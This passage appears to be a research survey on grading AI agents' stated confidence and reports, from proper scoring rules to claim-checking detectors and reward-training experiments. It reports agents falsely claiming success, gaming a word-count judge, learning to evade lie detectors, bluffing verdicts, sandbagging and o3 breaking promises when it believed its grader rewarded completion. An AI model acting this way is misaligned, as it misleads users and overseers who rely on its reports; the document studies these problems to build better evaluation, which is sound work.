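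Hartline and colleagues show that an exact solution exists when the forecaster submits all its forecasts before seeing any outcomes. Their measure splits the forecasts into two groups at a random cutoff, squares the total error in each group and averages over all cutoffs. Honest reports minimize its expected value. But it still measures only calibration, so over many fixes it would give nearly the same score to the agent that always writes "75%" and the one that sorts its fixes.

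Kalai and colleagues give two more reasons not to treat calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has zero calibration error, while one that answers every question correctly with 0% confidence has the worst possible. The first model would also get a perfect Brier score. A benchmark that grades stated probabilities therefore needs to report the success rate too. Otherwise, an agent could score very well by failing every task and stating 0% confidence.

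### Grading confidence during a run

A confidence estimate in the final report comes too late for a user deciding whether to step in. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) propose grading the agent's confidence at every step. After each action, the agent states the probability that the whole task will succeed. Once the outcome is known, the grader applies a proper scoring rule to each probability and takes a weighted average of the scores, which they call the Trajectory Proper Score.

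Suppose the payment agent puts its chance of success at 0.5 after reading the request, 0.8 after finding the faulty filter, and 0.75 after the staging server times out, because the agent can no longer find and repair a mistake. The default weights are larger for early steps, where a warning is most useful. For three steps, they are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. With the Brier score, the weighted loss is about 0.15 if the export works and 0.43 if it doesn't. Because every weight is positive and fixed in advance, the agent minimizes its expected loss by reporting its confidence honestly at each step, whether that confidence has risen or fallen.

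Simpler methods lose this property. If the grader scores only the last number, the agent can write anything before it without affecting its score. If the grader scores the average of the numbers, honest reports may not be the best strategy, because the agent can use an early number to offset a later one.

AUROC depends only on how the stated confidences rank the runs, not on their size. Raghu and colleagues showed this with Gemma 4 31B on 201 tau2-bench runs. Most of the model's stated confidences were close to 90%, 95% or 100%. Correcting them with a standard statistical method changed AUROC by only 0.01 but cut the average logarithmic loss by 5.67. Before the correction, the model's confidences were far worse than stating the average success rate at every step. Afterward, they were better by only 0.008.

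The first change is large partly because logarithmic loss heavily penalizes near-certain predictions that fail. The second figure is more informative about the agent. It shows that once the researchers had removed the agent's overconfidence, its stated probabilities gave a user almost no information about which runs would succeed.

Many runs end without an outcome because the agent reaches a step limit. Of 308 usable runs on WebShop, a simulated online store, 145 ended this way. They lasted 30 steps, while completed runs averaged about 10, and they probably involved harder tasks. The agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups. A grader who drops unfinished runs therefore leaves out many of the cases where a warning would have been most useful.

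Raghu and colleagues offer two ways to include unfinished runs. The exact method estimates how often the agent would have succeeded from the point where it stopped, for example by continuing the run many times. If the estimate is 30%, the grader gives 30% weight to the score for success and 70% to the score for failure. The pessimistic method counts every unfinished run as a failure. On WebShop, the pessimistic method raised the average score from −0.816 to −0.657, where higher is better. The score rose because the agent's corrected confidence was mostly low, which scores well on runs counted as failures, and not because the agent had improved.

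The pessimistic method rewards the agent for predicting whether it will succeed before the limit, not whether it would succeed with more time. That may well be the more relevant probability for a benchmark that gives 0 to any run that hits the limit.

Both methods assume that a run was stopped for reasons unrelated to how it was going. A fixed step limit can meet this condition, but a monitor that stops runs because they look hopeless doesn't. The researchers excluded another 192 WebShop runs because the agent's own malformed output had ended them. Their scores also require a yes-or-no outcome, so they don't yet cover tasks with partial credit.

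### When the report also wins approval

A proper score makes honesty the best strategy only if the agent gains nothing else from its report. Boutilier gives the example of a mayor who must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall. The mayor will rent the hall if the local weather forecaster reports a high enough chance of rain. A forecaster who is related to the hall's owner may exaggerate that chance, accepting a small loss of accuracy to secure the booking.

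Agents can face the same conflict when a user lets them deploy their own work if they state a high enough probability of success, and sends the work to a human reviewer otherwise. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyzes an agent that values both an accurate report and the approval that a high number brings. Approval could mean permission to act or first place on a leaderboard.

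Suppose that deploying a working export is worth 1 to the user, deploying a broken one is worth −L, with L = 4, and sending it to a reviewer is worth 0. The user then breaks even on deploying when the export has a 0.8 probability of working. The user grades the agent's stated probability with the Brier score and approves the export if that probability is at least 0.8. Approval is worth as much to the agent as a 0.01 reduction in Brier loss.

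The payment agent believes that its fix has a 0.75 chance of working. If it states 0.80, its expected Brier loss rises by (0.80 − 0.75)² = 0.0025, but it gains a reward of 0.01. Inflating the report improves the agent's expected score as long as the gap is less than √0.01 = 0.1, so a threshold of 0.8 lets through agents with true probabilities down to 0.7. For the payment export, approval has an expected value to the user of 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.25.

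The user can correct for this by raising the bar to 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9:

| Agent's true probability | Bar at 0.8 | Bar at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | States 0.65, rejected | States 0.65, rejected |
| 0.75 | States 0.80, approved by mistake | States 0.75, rejected |
| 0.85 | States 0.85, approved | States 0.90, approved |
| 0.95 | States 0.95, approved | States 0.95, approved |

With the bar raised to 0.9, the payment agent would have to add 0.15 to its estimate. This would lower its expected score by 0.0225, more than the gain from approval, so it reports its true estimate. Agents with estimates between 0.8 and 0.9 still gain by reporting 0.9. The user therefore approves exactly the work worth approving, even though some reports are inflated. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a bar of this kind sorts agents correctly under every strictly proper score, provided the gain from approval isn't too large.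 The bar's position depends on the score, and would be about 0.85 with the logarithmic score and a gain of 0.01.

The condition on the prize is restrictive. Under the Brier score, an agent at the break-even point of 0.8 loses at most (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 in expected score by overstating its confidence, even if it claims certainty. If approval is worth 0.09, any agent with a chance of success above 0.7 gains by claiming certainty, so even a bar at 1 lets it through. The user could then approve only a random 44% of the agents that claim certainty, which reduces the expected prize to about 0.04 and deters agents below 0.8 from making the claim. But this sends more than half of the good work to a reviewer. The logarithmic score avoids the problem in theory because an agent that claims certainty and is wrong incurs an infinite loss, so some bar below 1 works for any prize.

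Boutilier suggests instead that the mayor design the forecaster's reward so that it forms a proper score when combined with the benefit from the booking. In the export example, the user would deduct 0.01 whenever the agent won approval. This would cancel the prize, so the agent would report honestly and the bar could return to 0.8. Lovén and Tarkoma doubt that this is practical for AI agents, because the user usually can't deduct anything from an agent whose rewards were settled during training. Developers could still reduce the distortion by giving accuracy more weight, or approval less, when they set those rewards.

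All of this assumes that the user knows how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy, and nobody has a reliable estimate of this for a deployed model. The theoretical model also covers only a single decision with a yes-or-no outcome, and an agent that knows the bar and its own chance of success and chooses the report that benefits it most. The result concerns incentives, and neither paper tests whether current agents behave this way. An overconfident agent, such as those that Kaddour and colleagues tested, could clear even a correctly placed bar without misreporting strategically.

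Experience could help the user estimate the inflation, but slowly. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the inflation, so detecting an inflation of 0.1 takes on the order of a hundred runs, and detecting one of 0.05 takes four times as many.

The higher bar also protects only the person who sets it. Lovén and Tarkoma distinguish cases where the report only triggers a decision from cases where someone else relies on the number, such as a clinician reading a triage score. With the bar at 0.9, every agent with a true probability between 0.8 and 0.9 states 0.9. If that figure goes into the project notes for the payment export, the next agent to read them can't tell whether the first agent believed 81% or 90%.

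## Grading the report separately from the work

A proper scoring rule grades only the probability in an agent's report. Most of a report is made up of other claims, such as which file the agent changed and which tests it ran. A grader can check many of these claims against the transcript and give the run two scores, one for the task and one for the report.

*EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent had to deliver audio clips by an approved route. Both times, it tried a route before it had permission, and the tool rejected the call. The agent apologized for the error in one run, but in the other it falsely told the user that it had delivered the clips. It later got permission and delivered them in both runs. Both runs earned full reward, despite the false report in one, because the verifier checked only the choice of clips and the delivery receipt.

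### From report to score

The grader first splits the report into claims that a record could confirm or contradict. "Fixed and tested", for example, contains the claim that the export works and the claim that the integration test passed. Yang and colleagues merge repeated claims and leave out general explanations of how a tool works, because these aren't about the agent's own work.

Next, the grader looks for the relevant records. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), each claim comes with a pointer to its source. A program compares exact claims, such as a savings goal of $20,000, with the stored value. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model that receives only the claim and the cited passage, so confident language elsewhere in the report can't influence it. The system rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve, such as one agent's claim to have emailed a report.

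The record also has to cover the right version of the work. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but it had checked an older version, and the new one had not started.

The grader then decides whether the record supports the claim's full scope and certainty. Another agent wrote "All clean" after a code checker reported that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The checker's output showed that the check had run, but not that it had found no errors, and a later check found one. The grader also has to take hedges into account. The grading instructions in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) treat words such as "likely" and "often" as part of the claim, so a single exception doesn't refute a claim that something often happens.

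The simplest score is the share of claims that the records support. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) gives this formula and warns against awarding a perfect score to an output with no checkable claims. But a report can still omit problems and get a perfect score. "I changed the refund filter" contains one supported claim, so it scores 100%, the same as a report that also discloses the timeouts.

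### Three reports on the same work

Yang and colleagues propose a test for any such grader, though they haven't run it. The evaluator keeps the work and its records fixed and writes three reports on them: one overstated, one faithful and one over-hedged. All three should get the same task credit but different reporting scores.

The over-hedged report is included because a grader that penalizes only false claims encourages agents to say less. In one session, an agent listed seven places where it had added a tooltip, but in one of them it had added only supporting code. A faithful correction keeps the six accurate entries and flags the other one. Withdrawing the whole list would also remove the false claim, but the user would lose an accurate account of six changes.

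The share of supported claims fails this test, since every statement in an over-hedged report may be true. A better rule scores the report on what the user needs to know. For the payment export, that is what the agent changed, whether the integration test ran and whether the export works. For example, on each of these points, a report could earn 1 for a statement as precise as the record allows, 0.6 for a true but vaguer one and 0 for saying nothing, and lose 1 for a claim that the record contradicts or doesn't support. It could also lose 0.2 for each caveat that would be equally true of any repair.

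| Report | Change | Test | Does it work? | Needless caveats | Reporting score | Expected task credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated: "I changed the refund filter, the integration test passes and the export works." | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.75 |
| Faithful: "I changed the refund filter but could not run the integration test, so the fix is unconfirmed." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Over-hedged: "I adjusted some export code, and testing may be incomplete. The fix may work, but other causes are possible, environments differ, and you should review every change." | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 0.75 |

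The reporting scores stay the same whether or not the fix works. An empty report would score 0, so an agent gains one point by leaving the report empty instead of overstating, and three more by disclosing the gap. If the faithful report added "about 75% likely to work", a grader couldn't tell from the transcript whether that number was right and would have to use a proper scoring rule.

### How much should a hedge cost?

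The values 1, 0.6, 0 and −1 come from *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used them to score long factual answers. The 0.6, the score for a supported vague claim, determines how readily an agent should hedge. Suppose an agent is sure that the record supports a vague claim and thinks it supports a precise one with probability p. The precise claim has an expected score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which exceeds 0.6 only if p is above 0.8. The agent would need to be more than 95% sure of the precise claim if vague claims scored 0.9, but only more than 60% sure if they scored 0.2.

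Huang and colleagues compared several ways of editing 2,280 answers written by GPT-5.4, which contained 11,705 claims. The unedited answers averaged 0.846 points per claim. Withholding whole answers that looked doubtful lowered the average to 0.607, because it also removed many good claims. Deleting only the doubtful claims raised the average from 0.846 to 0.902, and replacing them with vaguer versions where possible raised it to 0.913. The last gain is small and depends on the 0.6.

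A cruder method is to count hedging phrases. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, penalizes phrases on a fixed list. Without the penalty, their frequency rose from 0.89 to 1.75 per hundred words. The penalty works, but a list of phrases can't distinguish a stock disclaimer from the one caveat the user needs. For agents' reports, penalizing caveats that don't correspond to any gap in the transcript is safer.

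### FaithDetector

Because checking every claim by hand would be too slow for a benchmark, Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check a coding agent's report against the part of the transcript that precedes it. The model is not given any later complaints from the user. Its instructions draw on the kinds of false claims the researchers had found in real sessions, such as overstated success and evidence from the wrong version. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence and a reason.

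The baseline was the same model, given the same records and a one-sentence request to find any unfaithful claims in the report. The researchers compared both with human annotations of 2,356 claims from 409 reports, sampled regardless of whether anyone had complained. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they published.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
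| Unfaithful claims caught | 421 of 484 (87%) | 289 of 484 (60%) |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 of 1,872 (2.2%) | 78 of 1,872 (4.2%) |

F1 combines two rates for a class of claims: what share of the claims the detector puts in the class belong there, and what share of the claims that belong there it finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for faithful claims and the F1 for unfaithful ones. FaithDetector's macro-F1 somewhat overstates how well it detects unfaithful claims, which is the harder job, since its F1 on those alone is 88.91%.

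These results are good enough for comparing agents over many reports. FaithDetector flagged 19.7% of the claims, and the annotators judged 20.5% unfaithful, so its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. It is less reliable on a single report. If errors are independent, a benchmark that failed any report with a flagged claim would wrongly fail about 13% of completely faithful reports with six claims, which is about the average number here.

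The test has other limits. The reports and the error categories came from different sessions in the same public collection, SWE-chat. The results exclude claims that the annotators couldn't settle. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector, and recommend using the detector as an aid to human reviewers. Nobody appears to have trained an agent against the detector, which would be a much harder test.

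### Confessions

An agent graded on apparent success has a reason to hide its failures if reporting them honestly could lower its score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this conflict in training. After the model gives its main answer, a system message prompts it to write a report on that answer, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer.

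In the payment example, the agent could tell the user "Fixed and tested", get whatever reward that earned, and then get more reward by confessing that the test never ran.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior, such as cheating on tests and inventing facts. Averaged across the tasks, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misbehavior.

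A more informative experiment used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of the sentence's actual length, and the judge often accepted these labels. The same judge graded the confessions, but they still became more accurate during training, until they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

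In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why the model didn't also learn to fool the judge in its confessions. Suppose an attempt at a hard task has a 10% chance of success and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so the trick earns more. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time. But an honest one only has to point to a specific fault, which is easy to verify, and it earns more if the judge accepts it more than half the time.

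This argument is convincing for faults like the staging server's timeouts, which anyone can find in the transcript once the agent mentions them. It is weaker for subtle faults. If a false confession would fool the judge 95% of the time, an honest one has to convince the judge even more often, but a judge that can't follow the explanation may reject it.

OpenAI reports that most missed confessions happened because ambiguous instructions confused the model or because it didn't realize it had made a mistake. In a follow-up with improved training, Barak and colleagues found that the model more often clearly admitted bad behavior it had previously said it was unsure about. That could reflect more careful checking as much as greater honesty. Results got worse on a test in which the model had a reason to do badly on purpose, because it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. It usually admitted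 to giving wrong answers but often didn't say why.

Confessions are also a limited remedy for overclaiming because they don't change the incentives for the main answer. The user may still receive "Fixed and tested" unless someone requests the confession and passes it on. And because the confession follows a fixed structure, the model may leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI describes the method as a way to expose bad behavior, not prevent it, and calls the work a small-scale proof of concept.

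### Detectors that agents can fool

A separate reporting score applies directly to the message the user reads, but it also gives the agent a reason to fool the detector. If each claim gains or loses 1 point, FaithDetector's measured error rates give an unfaithful claim an expected score of 0.13 − 0.87 = −0.74. Leaving the claim out scores 0, and a faithful claim averages about 0.96. The agent therefore scores best by making only faithful claims, as long as those error rates hold.

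RL can change them. A model tries many wordings during training, and any kind of false claim that escapes detection more than half the time has a positive expected score, even if the detector catches 87% of false claims overall. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), a model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies lied in 8% of its responses, while one trained with a detector that caught 57% learned to evade it. We can't predict from these results what would happen with FaithDetector, because its detection rate falls between the two and it does a different job.

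Records that the agent can't alter make evasion harder. Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, describes a programming task in which correct code passes 16 of 17 tests. The code fails the last test because the reference data lists two versions of a program in the wrong order, so the honest report is that the tests failed. Software outside the agent's control records each command and its result, and the grader compares the report with the last test run. A report that states no outcome, or every possible outcome, gets no credit. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all 16 of its runs, but the grader checks only one line of the report, written in a fixed format.

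### Claims that leave no record

Some claims can't be checked against any record. If an agent writes that it considered the currency table and decided it was not the cause, the transcript may contain no trace of this. Yang and colleagues couldn't settle 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected, because the records didn't establish the relevant state of the work.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that developers usually can't observe what a model believes, so a reward based only on its behavior can't directly reward sincere answers. But they can reward true answers, and an agent that wants this reward does best by giving the answer it thinks is most likely to be true. The paper compares such an agent to a football referee whose every decision is later checked by a perfect video review.

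This method can grade the claim that the export works, because someone can eventually run the test. If nobody can ever check a claim, the grader has to choose a default. Treating such claims as supported would encourage agents to make claims that no record can contradict, while treating them as false would penalize true accounts of an agent's reasoning. Giving them 0 points and publishing how many there were seems least harmful.

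### Honest reports on less work

An agent could also get a good reporting score by doing little and admitting it. On an earlier version of Ghosh's task, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 0 in all three runs but truthfully reported in two of them that the tests had failed. Those two reports deserve credit, but a user who needed working code still wouldn't have it.

Credit for honest reporting doesn't by itself favor idleness. If the scores for work and reporting are added, an agent that attempts the task and reports honestly can earn both, while an idle agent earns only the reporting score. Deductions for false claims could favor idleness, because an agent that does more has more to report and more chances to make a mistake. Grading a fixed list of points for each task, as in the payment table, reduces this risk. Yang and colleagues say it remains to be tested whether training on such scores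 would reduce the amount of work that agents complete.

### Choosing one model from two scores

A developer choosing a model needs a way to weigh the two scores. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) argues against averaging them, because a wrong answer and a false claim call for different responses. The paper leaves the benchmark's score unchanged and adds four checks: whether the benchmark's grader reproduces the result, whether the agent earned it through traceable work, whether the agent made a serious false claim of completion, and whether the result is stable over five runs. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes on a benchmark of professional tasks cleared all four checks.

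Their third check compares the agent's claim with the outcome, so it can miss an overclaim about work that succeeded. Smyth and colleagues avoid this by comparing reports with the transcript.

Requiring a run to pass every check also does nothing to encourage agents to report failure honestly. Ghosh's default reward is 1 only if both the code and the report are right, so a run with wrong code earns 0 whether or not the agent admits the failure. Ghosh publishes the parts of the reward separately, so developers can give partial credit for an honest report on unfinished work.

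A benchmark can also deduct points for false claims. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, rechecks each refuted claim before deducting points, and deducts only once for claims that stem from the same error. It also publishes the results of its claim checks separately from the main score. It doesn't deduct points for claims that are merely unsupported, so an agent could still write "Fixed" without having tested the export.

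Suppose one agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and sends 30 false reports, covering all 20 of its failures and 10 of its successes. A second agent completes 70 tasks and sends 5 false reports, all on failures. If only completed tasks with honest reports count, both agents score 70, although the first misreported every failure and the second misreported only 5 of its 30. If the score is instead the number of completed tasks minus a deduction for each false report, the second agent scores higher when the deduction is more than 0.4 of a completed task. Someone who reruns every test might set the deduction lower. The user with the payment export, who would discover a bad fix only when refunds went missing, would probably set it much higher.

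## Whether training on scores erodes honest reporting

Developers also use scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a grader's mistakes can change a model's behavior as well as its ranking. Three claims are easy to confuse: that common scores favor overclaiming, that training on such scores makes models overclaim, and that this training is why today's agents overclaim.

Whether scores favor overclaiming depends on the grader and can mostly be worked out with arithmetic. Overclaiming raises the expected score when a judge accepts some false claims of success, but the report doesn't affect the score when hidden tests do the grading. Experiments, mostly on small models doing short tasks, show that training on a reward that favors overclaiming can produce it. The evidence that such training explains overclaiming by today's agents is circumstantial.

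### Confidence before and after training

OpenAI reported in 2023 that the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but matched less well afterward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites that report as evidence that standard reinforcement learning often erodes calibration. But post-training changes many things at once, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of scoring. It also concerns probabilities inside the model, which can differ from the confidence it states to a user. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the confidence stated by models trained on human feedback was better calibrated than their internal probabilities.

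To isolate the effect of the reward, Damani and colleagues trained copies of one model in two ways. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small by current standards at 7 billion parameters. The training used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed.

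One copy earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other also stated its confidence, q, and lost points equal to its Brier score, so it earned 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. This second method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

A model that is right with probability p and states p as its confidence has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². If the agent in the payment example were trained this way, its average reward would be 0.56 if it stated 75% and 0.50 if it claimed certainty. Because p² rises with p, the model also increases its expected reward by giving the answer it thinks is most likely to be right.

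| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. The harm from rewarding only correctness is harder to see. On HotpotQA, training with that reward reduced calibration error because accuracy rose by 23 points. On the other tests, accuracy barely changed and calibration error grew by 0.06.

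Both results would make sense if the trained model stated nearly full confidence in almost every answer. If all of the calibration error is overconfidence, it equals average stated confidence minus accuracy, which puts the model's average confidence at about 93% before training and almost 100% afterward, on HotpotQA and the other tests alike. After training, stated confidence also no longer separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). Some of the rise may come from how the researchers asked for confidence. The untrained model gave it along with its answer, while the model trained on correctness completed a sentence added after its answer.

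Calibration error rose less in other models. On tests outside the training set, correctness-only training left OLMo-2-7B's error at 0.48 and raised Qwen3-8B's from 0.28 to 0.29, while RLCR reduced them to 0.20 and 0.17, respectively. The experiments are therefore good evidence that rewarding correctness alone leaves a model overconfident, but much weaker evidence that it causes the overconfidence.

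Prompting the correctness-trained Qwen2.5 model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less than RLCR training. In Damani and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, the prompt lowered the model's error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

### A sure payment for a claim nobody checks

A model may be overconfident without being dishonest. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied when training makes a model give a verdict that it could have shown to be false. They trained copies of the same models and varied only how much they rewarded an honest verdict.

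In the coding experiment, the model reads a short Python function and decides whether it is correct. Half the functions are correct, and the rest have one planted error. For example, one function should compute the nth term of an arithmetic progression, but it multiplies the step by n − 2 instead of n − 1. The model can prove the error with a counterexample. For a first term of 1, a step of 2 and n = 5, the right answer is 9, but the faulty function returns 7. A program can confirm this by running both versions. However, passing tests doesn't prove that a function has no errors.

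The reward therefore has an unchecked part and a checked part:

- "Correct" earns b, whether or not it is true.
- "Buggy" earns r if the counterexample works.
- "Buggy" earns 0 if the counterexample fails.

When a function is faulty, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns a reward of b. An honest attempt earns r with probability p, the model's success rate at finding counterexamples, so its expected reward is pr. The bluff has the higher expected reward when pr/b is below 1.

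The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model answer each question several times and makes answers whose reward is above the group's mean more likely. Suppose k of the n answers to a question about a faulty function are bluffs. On average, a bluff's reward minus the group's mean is (n − k)/n × (b − pr), and an honest attempt's reward minus the mean is k/n × (pr − b). So any group that contains both kinds of answer pushes the model, on average, toward bluffing if b is larger than pr and toward honesty if pr is larger.

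An agent that has failed its task is in a worse position when a judge sometimes accepts false claims of success. Admitting the failure earns nothing, so r and the ratio are both 0, however capable the agent is.

### Why the threshold moves

Most of the experiments used logic puzzles, which a program can generate and check exactly. In each puzzle, the model gets some facts and rules and has to decide whether a goal follows from them. It earns b for answering that the goal follows, even without a proof. It earns r for answering that the goal doesn't follow if it also correctly lists everything that does. Honesty here is the share of puzzles whose goal doesn't follow on which the model answers that it doesn't.

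Bottman and Oblomkov compared this reward with a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random, with probability equal to the model's initial success rate, regardless of the list. Both give the same average reward at the start, but the lottery gives no extra reward for improvement. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model with an initial success rate of 0.77.

| pr/b at the start | Final honesty with the checker | Final honesty with the lottery |
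|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% (three runs) | 0% |
| 0.93 | 35% and 76% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68–85% (four runs) | 0–1% (four runs) |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

The simple threshold predicts most of this, but with the checker some runs stayed honest slightly below it. In the four runs at 0.95, honesty first fell to between 6% and 48%. But the checker rewarded only correct lists, so the model's success rate rose to about 0.86, which lifted the ratio above 1, and honesty then recovered. The race in the paper's title is whether the model's honest attempts become good enough to be worth making before bluffing replaces them. With the lottery, the attempts never improve, and honesty collapsed in every run below the threshold.

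A different effect makes honesty dip early in training even when the ratio is above 1. On correct functions, only the verdict "correct" is rewarded, so training on them makes the model more likely to give that verdict. The same parameters produce its verdicts on faulty functions, so it also becomes more likely to call those correct. Bottman and Oblomkov show that a training step increases honesty only if p̃r/b is greater than 1 + κ. Here p̃ is the success rate on faulty functions, weighted toward those on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the strength of the effect from correct functions. The effect fades once the model gives the same verdict every time on correct functions, because a group of identical verdicts has no above-average answers to reinforce.

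### When honesty pays too much

For the two code models, this pull was initially so strong that the ratio had to be about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the start. The table shows how often, after training, each model called a faulty function buggy and a correct function correct.

| pr/b | Qwen coder: faulty called buggy | Qwen coder: correct called correct | Phi-3.5: faulty called buggy | Phi-3.5: correct called correct |
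|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At 1.25, the two models' detection rates for faulty functions fell to 0% and 7%, and were still recovering when training ended.

At a ratio of 3.00, both models called about half of the correct functions buggy. This lost them points, since no counterexample can work on a correct function. The large reward for catching faulty functions had made them so likely to answer "buggy" that they did so on correct functions too. Measurements made before training had put the ceiling for the ratio at about 2.2. In another run, the Qwen coder trained only on faulty functions, and after 30 steps it called every correct function buggy.

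A developer who rewards agents heavily for admitting failure might therefore end up with agents that report failure even when their work is good. Nobody has shown this for agents' reports, but the possibility is a reason to include successful runs in any training on honest reporting and to count false admissions of failure as well as false claims of success.

Training on scores can also teach a model to falsely say "I don't know" about problems it could solve. In a third setting, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered grade-school math problems. It earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and lost λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to every score gives the same choice as before, with a sure λ for abstaining and 1 + λ for a correct answer. The model was right on about 70% of the problems it answered, so answering at that accuracy would break even with abstaining at a penalty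 of about 2.3. In two runs with a ratio of 0.78, which corresponds to a penalty of about 9, the model ended up refusing almost every problem. A model that responded sensibly to that penalty would still have answered the problems it was more than 90% sure of.

The models that collapsed into bluffing on the logic puzzles also retained information about which goals were reachable. Before training, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell reachable goals from unreachable ones. In ten collapsed models, the same probe still ranked the two kinds of goal correctly in 92 to 99% of pairs. With its original cutoff, however, it labeled most of the unreachable goals as reachable, so training had changed the internal signal as well as the answer.

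This is the strongest evidence in the section that training can produce overclaiming, because copies of one model started with the same average reward and ended up at opposite extremes. But the models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps, and each code result comes from a single run. The researchers also designed the reward to favor bluffs, so the results don't show how often commercial training does the same.

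### A large model that follows its grader

Evidence from a much larger model comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far the behavior of OpenAI's o3 depended on what it believed its grader rewarded. They used copies of the model saved at different points in its RL training, before any safety training.

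Behavior alone usually can't show whether a model is trying to help or to score well, because both aims lead to the same actions whenever the grader rewards helpful work. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also unreliable, since a capable model may recognize the test. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented news articles, memos and papers. One copy was trained on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In another copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The documents described what each party rewarded but not how AI models behaved, so neither copy had an example to imitate.

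In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, OpenAI's post on the experiment, reports the same pattern in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later copies sided with the grader more often than the earlier ones did. Their choices between other parties, such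 as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

Before it read any documents, the late copy already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate it showed when it believed that only completion counted. The early copy wasn't especially honest by default either. Both sets of documents lowered its rate of promise-breaking well below the starting level, probably because they drew attention to promises and honesty in general.

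The experiment shows that late in training o3's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well. It doesn't show that o3's real graders rewarded false reports, and it doesn't cover the version that OpenAI released after safety training. It also compares honesty at just two points in one training run. The 9% is encouraging in one respect, because the same model almost always kept its promise when it believed that honesty would score well. But a model like that may be honest only where it expects a grader to check.

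Claude models show signs of similar sensitivity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, during training, Claude Fable 5 increasingly distinguished between environments it could exploit for reward and those it couldn't. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell.

### Explanations for today's agents

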